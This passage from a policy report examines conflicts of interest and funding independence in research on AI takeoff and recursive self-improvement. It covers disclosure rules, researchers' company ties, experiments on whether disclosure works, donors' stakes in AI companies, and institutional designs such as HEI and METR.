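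Besiroglu said the holdout already enabled Epoch to verify OpenAI's results, but according to the fuller account, Epoch was still finalising it, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score on launch day. It would also have been a fairly imprecise check. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, chance alone could easily put its score on the other 50 between about 12% and 38%. Only a score below about 12% would have been good evidence that access had helped.

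Although FrontierMath was not a study of RSI, a takeoff study could have the same arrangement. Its acknowledgements might truthfully thank a company for its support without disclosing that the company owned the test and had most of the answers. The case also shows that a funder can control when readers learn who paid. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access inflated o3's score.

### What the rules require

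Medical journals ask for the most disclosure, and many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) that every author fills in. Authors list all support for the study since its planning began, including materials and help with writing. They also list related interests of any value from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees, shares and gifts of equipment or services. Under the committee's *Recommendations*, authors should also describe their access to the data, the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and any restrictions on submitting the paper for publication.

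Anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must disclose certain financial interests to their own university or institute. The rules also cover the interests of their spouses and dependent children. The institution decides whether an interest is a conflict and how to manage it. For a company listed on a stock exchange, researchers must disclose payments from the previous 12 months and current shareholdings if the two together exceed $5,000. For a private company, they must disclose payments above $5,000 and any shares.

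These rules can have odd results. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, a researcher bound by them would have had to declare even a single share in the company. Afterwards, the same researcher could hold 60 shares, worth $4,980 at the offer price of $83, and declare nothing, provided they had received no payments from Anthropic. Yet the shares would be easier to sell after the listing, so the researcher might have more reason to care about next month's news about the company.

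The large AI conferences require less disclosure. NeurIPS requires the final version of an accepted paper to declare its funding and the authors' related financial interests outside the work. Its guidance uses a 36-month period, like the medical form's, and counts support in kind, such as donated computer chips, as funding. ICML's template only suggests thanking funding agencies and corporate sponsors in the acknowledgements. ICML also collects authors' conflicts of interest, but it uses them to avoid assigning papers to the authors' colleagues for review. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference, does not require a statement of interests.

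The table applies the 2025 conference rules. "Not named" means the rule does not specifically mention the item, though a careful author might still declare it.

| Rule | Free model use | Access to company data | Shares | Company veto over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes, as support or a gift of services | Yes | Yes, of any value | Yes, as a restriction on submission |
| US Public Health Service | Not named, unless it amounts to payment | No | Above $5,000 with payments if listed; any amount if private | No |
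| NeurIPS | Yes, as support in kind | Not named | Yes, if related to the work | Not named |
| ICML | Optional | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| arXiv | No | No | No | No |

If the ICMJE's rules had applied, Epoch could not have published its FrontierMath paper in November 2024 without breaking either the rules or its contract. It would have had to negotiate better terms or wait. Epoch posted the paper on arXiv, which did not force that choice. Strict rules help researchers negotiate, because they can show the rules to a company's lawyers and say that a secret sponsor would make the work unpublishable.

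Much of the research on takeoff appears on arXiv, forums, and company and non-profit websites, where authors decide what to disclose. Some disclose a great deal, and METR's statement about its redactions, for example, went further than NeurIPS would have required. But when an author discloses nothing, readers cannot tell whether the author has no conflicts or was not asked about them.

### Missing employers and the "personal capacity" label

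Authors sometimes don't disclose even their jobs. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers who argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had company positions that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. Regulation could affect all of these companies, so policymakers might have read the argument differently had they known about these positions.

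The closest thing to a reply is a note the authors added to the article in October 2024, before the criticism. It said that "several" of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues considered the note inadequate, and they were right, because it identified neither the people nor the companies. Their suggestion that the ties were "conveniently hidden" is harder to support, since the positions were publicly known and the authors may have followed the common academic habit of signing with a university address. Still, a reader with only the article would have had to look up all 17 names to find the ties.

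The same issue came up two years later with a paper on takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, all listed with their employers. Anton Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The paper listed Dawn Song only under the University of California, Berkeley, but she was also Meta's vice-president of AI research, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*. Her appointment was already public, as the South China Morning Post had described her as Meta's new research chief three months earlier in Chow (2026), *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*.

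Stan reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*, a Polish news report, stated that they signed in their own names and did not represent their employers. The Greek technology site Infocom reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper and that Anthropic did not respond.

The label means that the paper is not company policy. OpenAI's chief scientist signed a paper recommending outside auditors, but that does not commit OpenAI to accepting them. The label doesn't disclose the authors' interests, though. OpenAI still pays Pachocki, and Clark is still a co-founder of Anthropic, whatever capacity they write in. It also doesn't show whether anyone at their companies read a draft or could have stopped them from signing.

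Readers can easily miss a statement that authors are writing in a personal capacity. Olson's (2026) Axios article, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, identified the paper's authors by their senior posts at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic but did not mention that they were writing in a personal capacity. The omission is understandable, since the paper was news largely because of their jobs.

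It is also hard to separate Clark from Anthropic in the paper itself. Its figure for the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote for the company. He therefore signed as an individual a paper that relied on his own work for Anthropic. Readers should treat the figure as Anthropic's evidence, though that does not make it wrong.

Other parts of the argument depend much less on who signed the paper. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. They publish the calculation, in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. A critic can change any of these numbers and redo the calculation without inside access to a company. The paper also cites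 Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI leads, which nobody outside the company can recalculate.

The recommendations also count somewhat in the authors' favour, because they include measures that would restrict the signatories' own employers. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research organisation where one of the lead authors works, lists auditors embedded in leading companies and a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities. However, rules for a whole industry can also protect its leaders.

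The acknowledgements list people who helped with feedback, figures and a translation, but include no funders and no information about who owns shares in an AI company, although a full statement of interests would have taken a few lines.

### Do people use disclosures well?

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators a suggested value.

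Cain and colleagues paid some advisers more when the estimator they advised was accurate, and gave others a conflict of interest by paying them more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators but not others.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
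| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

The estimators were more sceptical when they knew about the conflict. They went about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they did not know. But disclosure also led the advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4, so the estimates still went up. Advisers earned more after disclosure, and estimators earned less. Cain and colleagues suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

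An official who asks a company how quickly its AI is improving is in a similar position to the estimators who saw the jar from across the room, because the company knows much more than the official does. A published study with open data is different because other researchers can check the data themselves. An author caught exaggerating may also lose their reputation, whereas the students had little reputation to lose.

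Later experiments found that how well disclosure works depends on what other options people have. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. This may be disclosure's most useful effect, but it requires that people be able to avoid the conflict, and a researcher can turn down a consulting fee much more easily than access to unreleased models.

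*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found another problem with disclosure. People trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. They felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict or when they could decide in private. Someone reading a paper at home is unlikely to feel this pressure, but a minister meeting a company's chief executive might. It would be better for a civil servant to point out the conflict before the meeting.

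Experiments with doctors and scientific reviewers are closer to the way people read research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones.

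Those doctors may have overreacted, at least to the rigorous trials, while the estimators in the coin experiment did not react enough. Reviewers at a medical journal hardly reacted. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see the authors' ICMJE disclosures. Both groups rated the papers' quality at about 2.7 out of 5. The experiment cannot show whether the reviewers correctly judged the papers on their merits or ignored useful information, because nobody knew how good the papers really were.

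Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with studies of recursive self-improvement. Researchers could easily show policymakers the same takeoff forecast with different funding statements, then ask them for their own forecasts. People who learn only that a conflict exists have to guess how much to adjust for it, and results from other fields suggest that they often guess badly.

### A model disclosure for a takeoff study

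A better disclosure would show readers how much the result depends on the company. The example below is for an imaginary study by three university researchers, Drs A, B and C. They measured how much AI speeds up research at Company X, then forecast how soon the company would make progress that would have taken five years at its old pace.

The row on public data is the most useful for deciding how much to adjust. Readers who distrust Company X's records can use the lower figure, while others can see what the records add.

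| Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Money | Company X paid $400,000 towards the study. The university paid $100,000. |
| Free model use | Company X provided model use worth $150,000 at customer prices. With its payment, it supplied 85% of the study's resources. |
| Data | Company X owns the project records. The authors asked to see 30 projects, and the company chose 12. None of the 12 was an abandoned project. |
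| Design and analysis | The authors chose the measure of speed-up and published their analysis plan before they received any records. Two Company X employees explained the records and commented on a draft. |
| Publication | Company X could delay publication for up to 60 days and redact confidential information, but could not veto the paper. It removed two of nine tables, both about computing power. |
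| Effect of the redactions | Readers can check the speed-up without the missing tables. They cannot check the finding that computing power is unlikely to slow progress. |
| Shares and payments | Dr A has share options in Company X worth about $40,000. The other authors and all three authors' immediate families have none. Apart from the support above and Dr B's salary, no author has received money from an AI company in the past 36 months. |
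| Jobs | Dr B worked for Company X until March 2025. Dr C declined a job there in June 2026. |
| Future access | The authors hope to study Company X's next model. The company has not yet decided whether to let them. |
| Company X's interest in the result | A high speed-up could attract investors. It could also require stricter precautions under the company's own safety policy. |
| Result with company data | AI speeds up research 1.8 times, so five years' progress would take 2.8 years. |
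| Result with public data only | AI speeds up research 1.4 times, so five years' progress would take 3.6 years. |
| Other analyses | The authors ran four analyses of the speed-up and report all of them. |
| Outside checks | The code and anonymised task times are public. Company X has agreed to let a second research team inspect the two missing tables. |

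## Do researchers without company funding have conflicts too?

Researchers who take no money from AI companies can still gain or lose from their findings about takeoff. Their donors may own shares in those companies. The researchers may hope to work for an AI company, or may have built a reputation on a forecast that new evidence could contradict.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in donations on Epoch AI's public list, or 96%, not counting one donation of undisclosed size. The list excludes donations below $70,000 and income from contracts, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower, but Epoch would still struggle to replace Coefficient's money.

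Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Anthropic (2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led that round, and former Google head Eric Schmidt also invested, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Tallinn has given Epoch $600,000, and Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has funded one of Epoch's mathematics projects. Early backers of Anthropic are therefore the main source of Epoch's donations.

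Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents*. The shares were worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025, and far more by the time Anthropic went public a year later. Neither the couple nor their foundation has a stake in OpenAI.

It is less clear which non-profit has the shares. The couple's spokesman declined to name it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* includes statements from both Moskovitz, who has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who has said that they did not literally go to Coefficient. These statements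 could both be true, because Coefficient is legally separate from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show whether it holds the shares, because it groups private investments under general headings.

The transfer means the couple will not get richer if Anthropic succeeds. But the non-profit will have more to give away, and some of that could go to research on AI. This is a weaker interest than a private one, and Moskovitz's public position conflicts with it. He said in November that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

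Tallinn has a much larger personal interest. He put about $60 million into Anthropic and now owns roughly 1.15% of it, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, according to a Forbes estimate in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. His exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Tallinn told Äripäev only that later funding rounds had heavily diluted it (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). If Forbes is right, a 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by $156 million, 260 times what he gave Epoch.

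Tallinn has a conflict of interest by the standard definition, though his motives may be excellent. He seems unlikely to be paying for research to raise the value of his AI investments, since he has warned about AI for years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said that he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care" and that the plan had failed.

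Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is known for predicting a fast takeoff, gave Epoch $200,000 to try out a new benchmark. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, among the significant investors in one of Anthropic's later funding rounds. He would gain money and credibility from evidence that AI is accelerating.

Epoch also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". The shares should rise if AI advances quickly, when the public needs more research on AI, and fall if AI stalls, when Epoch's work is less urgent. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives Epoch a stake in the trend it measures. Epoch does not say how much it has invested. If it owned $3 million of these shares, a 20% rise would earn it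 $600,000, as much as Tallinn's donation. An Epoch report could hardly move a large chip maker's share price that far, so although the investment gives Epoch's staff a reason to hope for fast progress, they have little to gain by exaggerating it.

### Does the money influence the research?

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on Anthropic's share price because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund organisations that support METR. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. METR refuses donations from AI companies' staff, but that policy would not exclude a donor who owns shares in a company without working there.

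Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, METR would profit from a favourable review only if the review raised Anthropic's share price, the non-profit sold or borrowed against its shares, and some of the proceeds reached METR. METR had $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it had little need for that money. In its November reports, METR also criticised how Anthropic had described its own acceleration. A more plausible worry is that METR's staff know what their donors believe and would rather not disappoint them.

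The link between AI companies' share prices and independent research will probably grow stronger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes, although Berger said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". One widely cited estimate puts the philanthropic assets connected with Anthropic and OpenAI at $370 billion. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, or about $18.5 billion if the companies' valuations halved.

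The Next Web concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is true of the total budget for scrutiny, but a single study would rarely change the valuations enough to affect its authors' grants. Journalists have the same problem. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined the expected donations and disclosed that Coefficient was the publication's main funder.

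### Careers and shares

Some researchers and grant-makers move to the companies they used to study or fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's technical staff. Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive. He had those ties long before he took the job, so a disclosure form limited to employers would have missed them.

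Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic to work on the character and principles the company tries to give Claude. He wrote publicly that he expected to accept shares. A critic replied that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. One remedy they discussed was to pay safety staff the same total amount in cash instead of shares.

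Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would greatly reduce it. He still planned to take them for now, because of what he could donate and because he valued his security and freedom, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. He also pointed out that cash salaries can bias people, since an employee who annoys colleagues may lose their job. He thought that if safety staff earned less than their colleagues, the companies would find it harder to attract good people to safety work.

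Another Anthropic employee defended holding shares. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and could not recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee's better argument was that colleagues' shares would fund many of the same charities, so anyone who cared about those charities would want Anthropic to prosper even if they owned no shares. This is probably correct, but it makes the conflict wider than one person's holding without showing that it is harmless.

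A pledge to donate shares can increase what a researcher has at stake. Anthropic offered relatively early employees a three-to-one match on up to half of their shares. Suppose a safety researcher has $700,000 in shares and is about to report a problem that will reduce the price by 10%. Without a pledge, the researcher would lose $70,000. If the researcher has pledged half and the company matches the pledge in shares, charities are due to receive $350,000 × 4 = $1.4 million. The price drop would then reduce the donation by $140,000 and the value of the researcher's remaining shares by $35,000.

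| Arrangement | Researcher's loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $70,000 | None |
| Pledges half, with a three-to-one match | $35,000 | $140,000 |
| Receives cash instead | None | None |

If a researcher cares more about the charities than about personal wealth, the pledge to donate shares gives them a stronger reason not to report the problem. Paying them in cash instead of shares avoids both the personal loss and the loss to the charities, so it is the better arrangement for people who judge whether a model is safe. It would not remove the conflict for an outside researcher who hopes to be offered shares later.

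Researchers who start companies can gain the most. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to create it, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In its 2021 announcement, Anthropic listed scaling laws among its team's earlier research. These laws describe how models improve with more computing power and data, and the new company's prospects depended on them. Nobody has shown that the founders' later plans influenced that research. But researchers can't declare an interest in a company that doesn't exist yet, so readers of older papers should check what their authors did later.

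### A study by people who doubted fast takeoff

Researchers can also want a result because they have already predicted it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer research questions that have no automatic score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each of two questions from unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into traits and adjust them separately. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

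Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computer chips. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

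Some of the core team were already known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into runaway superintelligence soon. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-wrote one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and discuss how their beliefs could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

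The scores are fairly safe from this objection. Both agents' papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either. The team also helped the agents by giving them an extra day and asking them to rewrite unintelligible drafts. Before the results came in, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so they did not consider failure certain. The team also reported that nine of 11 respondents had been too pessimistic in expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

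Conflicts of interest could more easily influence how researchers explain the scores. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgment and a lack of creativity, which would be a serious obstacle to RSI. Some of their co-authors blamed faulty reasoning or premature commitment to one idea, which might be easier to fix. Two papers are too few to show which explanation is right, and companies have released stronger models since. The team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

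Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences paid for the study, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its model. Donors with ties to Anthropic therefore funded a finding that Anthropic's model could not do research unaided, which counts against the view that donors' shares determine the results.

People who became known for predicting fast takeoff have a similar conflict in the other direction. The AI Futures Project owes much of its prominence to "AI 2027", and would probably lose attention and support if AI research stalled. But it publishes forecasts with dates, so people will be able to tell if it is wrong. A sceptic who says only that takeoff is unlikely to happen soon has less risk of being proved wrong.

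Funders have predictions to defend as well. Berger told Smith that events were bearing out what his colleagues had predicted many years ago. A grant-maker who believes this may judge researchers who share those expectations to be more competent. Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection could then apply to a charity, with shared beliefs in place of profit.

### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

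There are good reasons not to treat beliefs as conflicts of interest. Every competent researcher has some opinion about takeoff, so excluding everyone with an opinion would leave no competent researchers to study it. Opinions, unlike shareholdings, can also be based on evidence. And if expecting a result were enough to discredit it, critics could dismiss almost any study.

Friends and colleagues may influence people more than money does. The Anthropic employee who defended holding shares guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views of AI at least ten times as much as owning shares did. Shareholders have a reason to believe this, and nobody appears to have measured either effect among takeoff researchers. Still, the standard account of conflicts of interest counts recognition, along with money, as a secondary interest.

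The disagreement is easier to resolve by asking what a researcher would lose by changing their mind. A researcher who has an audience, donors and a public record of predictions could lose followers, funding and credibility, which is a conflict of interest even if no company is involved. A private hunch is only a possible source of bias, because the researcher would lose nothing by abandoning it.

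Either kind of bias can make a test less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that agents will be able to do open-ended research within two years. With fair grading, today's agents would fail a test 40% of the time if that prediction is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. A failure should reduce the reader's estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If sceptical graders are so harsh that the agents would fail 90% of the time if the prediction is right and 95% if it is wrong, a failure should reduce the estimate only to 49%. Lenient grading by believers would similarly make a success uninformative.

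Researchers can sell shares or find another donor, but they can't give up an opinion as easily. It is more practical for believers and sceptics to design a test together and agree on how to grade it before seeing any results. Kirgis and colleagues have invited people who disagree with them to do this in their follow-up studies.

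## Which funding arrangements protect independence?

A funder can influence research by choosing the question, choosing the researchers, stopping publication or threatening to withdraw funding. Funding arrangements differ in who has each of these powers. Research on recursive self-improvement is also harder to keep independent because even a company that provides no funding can refuse to share the data a study needs.

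### Refusing company money

METR refuses company money and also donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could avoid the rule by asking a charitable fund to make the donation.

METR used to be less strict. In an earlier appeal for donations, it said it was open to money from companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. On those terms, an organisation with $10 million in income could have taken almost $5 million from people whose employers it was assessing.

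The stricter rule probably now means turning down more money, because Anthropic's employees have billions of dollars to give away. So far METR has managed without their donations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of the group's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR recently received $71 million in commitments, almost five times the $15 million total, although donors may pay it over several years. METR plans to spend some of the money on tracking RSI. Few other research groups could replace company money so easily.

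The bar still allows money from outside investors in AI companies, and METR lists Eric Schmidt's Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose in its reports any that remain. How well such a policy works depends partly on who has to step aside. At Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

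METR still uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Suppose an evaluator spends $8 million a year from donors and also uses $2 million worth of free tokens. If the companies stopped supplying the tokens, the evaluator would have to raise 25% more or do less work. Donors could remove this dependence by paying for the tokens at customer prices. But donors could not buy access to unreleased models, because companies don't sell it to the public.

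*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In its study of 12 African AI evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources never achieved more than partial independence. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition, which judges independence by whether evaluators can carry on without a provider's consent. The finding still fairly describes METR's position at Anthropic.

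Refusing payment does not give an evaluator the right to publish, either. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic in November 2026 because it had negotiated better terms of access.

### Taking company money on conditions

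Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid fairly and generally asks companies for the market price. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The biosecurity group SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no payment. It discloses in its public reports whether the company paid.

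A fixed fee removes the reward for a particular result, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. This incentive is hard to avoid, even under Epoch AI's policy of charging at least as much as a consultant would. Suppose a project costs Epoch $300,000 and a consultant would charge $400,000. If Epoch charges $300,000, it does the company a $100,000 favour. If it charges $400,000, it makes a $100,000 profit, and it says it uses profits mainly to fund its public research. It would lose that funding if the company hired someone else next time. The market price is probably the better choice, as long as no single company supplies much of the profit.

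Epoch also asks whether a potential partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the work will deepen Epoch's understanding, and whether the results will be public. The first test favours partners such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also have the most to gain or lose from the findings. Epoch allows exceptions to the third, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Epoch judges these questions itself, and an outsider can't easily tell when a partner has failed one. Its promise to disclose all industry sponsorship and data agreements is easier to enforce, because a journalist who found an undisclosed contract could show that Epoch had broken it.

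None of these conditions stops a company from choosing its evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how banks bought credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

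A company that chooses its own evaluators can distort the published findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the evidence on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of research is ambiguous, and each of three evaluators has an independent 40% chance of concluding that it has not. If someone else assigns one evaluator, a company that wants this answer has a 40% chance of getting it. If the company can hire all three confidentially and publish only the report it likes best, its chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing every assessment before it begins.

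### A board between the funders and the researchers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which funds research on air pollution, has taken money from vehicle makers for more than 45 years without letting them choose the researchers. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), by HEI's then president, traces this arrangement to a 1977 legal requirement that vehicle makers test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each side produced science to defend its own position. They set up HEI together in 1980.

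The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee selects studies by competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. HEI publishes every result, favourable or not, with the Review Committee's commentary. HEI has full access to the underlying data and takes no policy positions. Sponsors can suggest priorities for its five-year plans, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

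HEI's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society when it tightened its air pollution limits in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the findings were reliable. Critics could not download the health records because they were confidential.

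HEI arranged for independent researchers to reanalyse both studies with access to all the data. In 2000 they confirmed the original findings without exposing the participants' records, according to HEI's *Annual Report 2025*. An institute that depended on vehicle makers for much of its money had thus supported the evidence for stricter pollution limits. HEI itself presents this as a success, and one case can't show whether its nearly 400 studies and reviews are free of a funding effect. But the case is good evidence that the arrangement can produce a result that industry would not have chosen.

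The dispute continued after the reanalysis. Scott Pruitt, who led the EPA from 2017, revived the complaint about "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. Harvard researchers had by then reached a similar conclusion using Medicare records, which far more researchers can obtain. Research on RSI could likewise begin with a confidential check, followed later by a test on more widely available data.

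HEI's committees protect individual studies better than they protect its budget. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while its EPA contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The accounts give no reason for the change, and total EPA support increased. Still, the figures show how much a funder can shift an institute's work between subjects without interfering in any individual study.

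An institute for RSI would need some changes to this design. HEI's original funders had opposing interests, so each had a reason to reject a board that favoured the other. AI companies compete, but they share an interest in avoiding some kinds of regulation, so a government or another outside funder would have to provide the opposing interest. The institute would also need to make data access a condition of membership, because researchers can measure a car's exhaust without the maker's help but can't do the same with an unreleased model. It would have to work faster than HEI too, since Anthropic, for example, releases several models a year. HEI had completed only four of 49 projects when US government auditors reviewed it in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*.

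### Pooled funds in AI

AI companies already pool some money for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The other backers were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and two foundations, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The fund, which had just over $10 million, supports research on testing the most capable models and making them safer, so takeoff is at most a small part of what it covers.

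The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, initially managed the fund. Longterm Wiki reproduces an announcement that one group of projects was selected from more than 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process". Competition is a good sign, but an applicant would also want to know who appointed the reviewers and whether a member company could object to a project. HEI's rules cover both points.

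The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, also combines government and company support. Because a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it, companies have a harder time controlling which projects it funds, although they can still decide whether to contribute to the next round.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a larger common fund for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in its founding members and the initial funding. An evaluator that criticised one company would then have less to fear from that company. But if the Forum also ran the fund, the companies under assessment would collectively control the evaluators' income.

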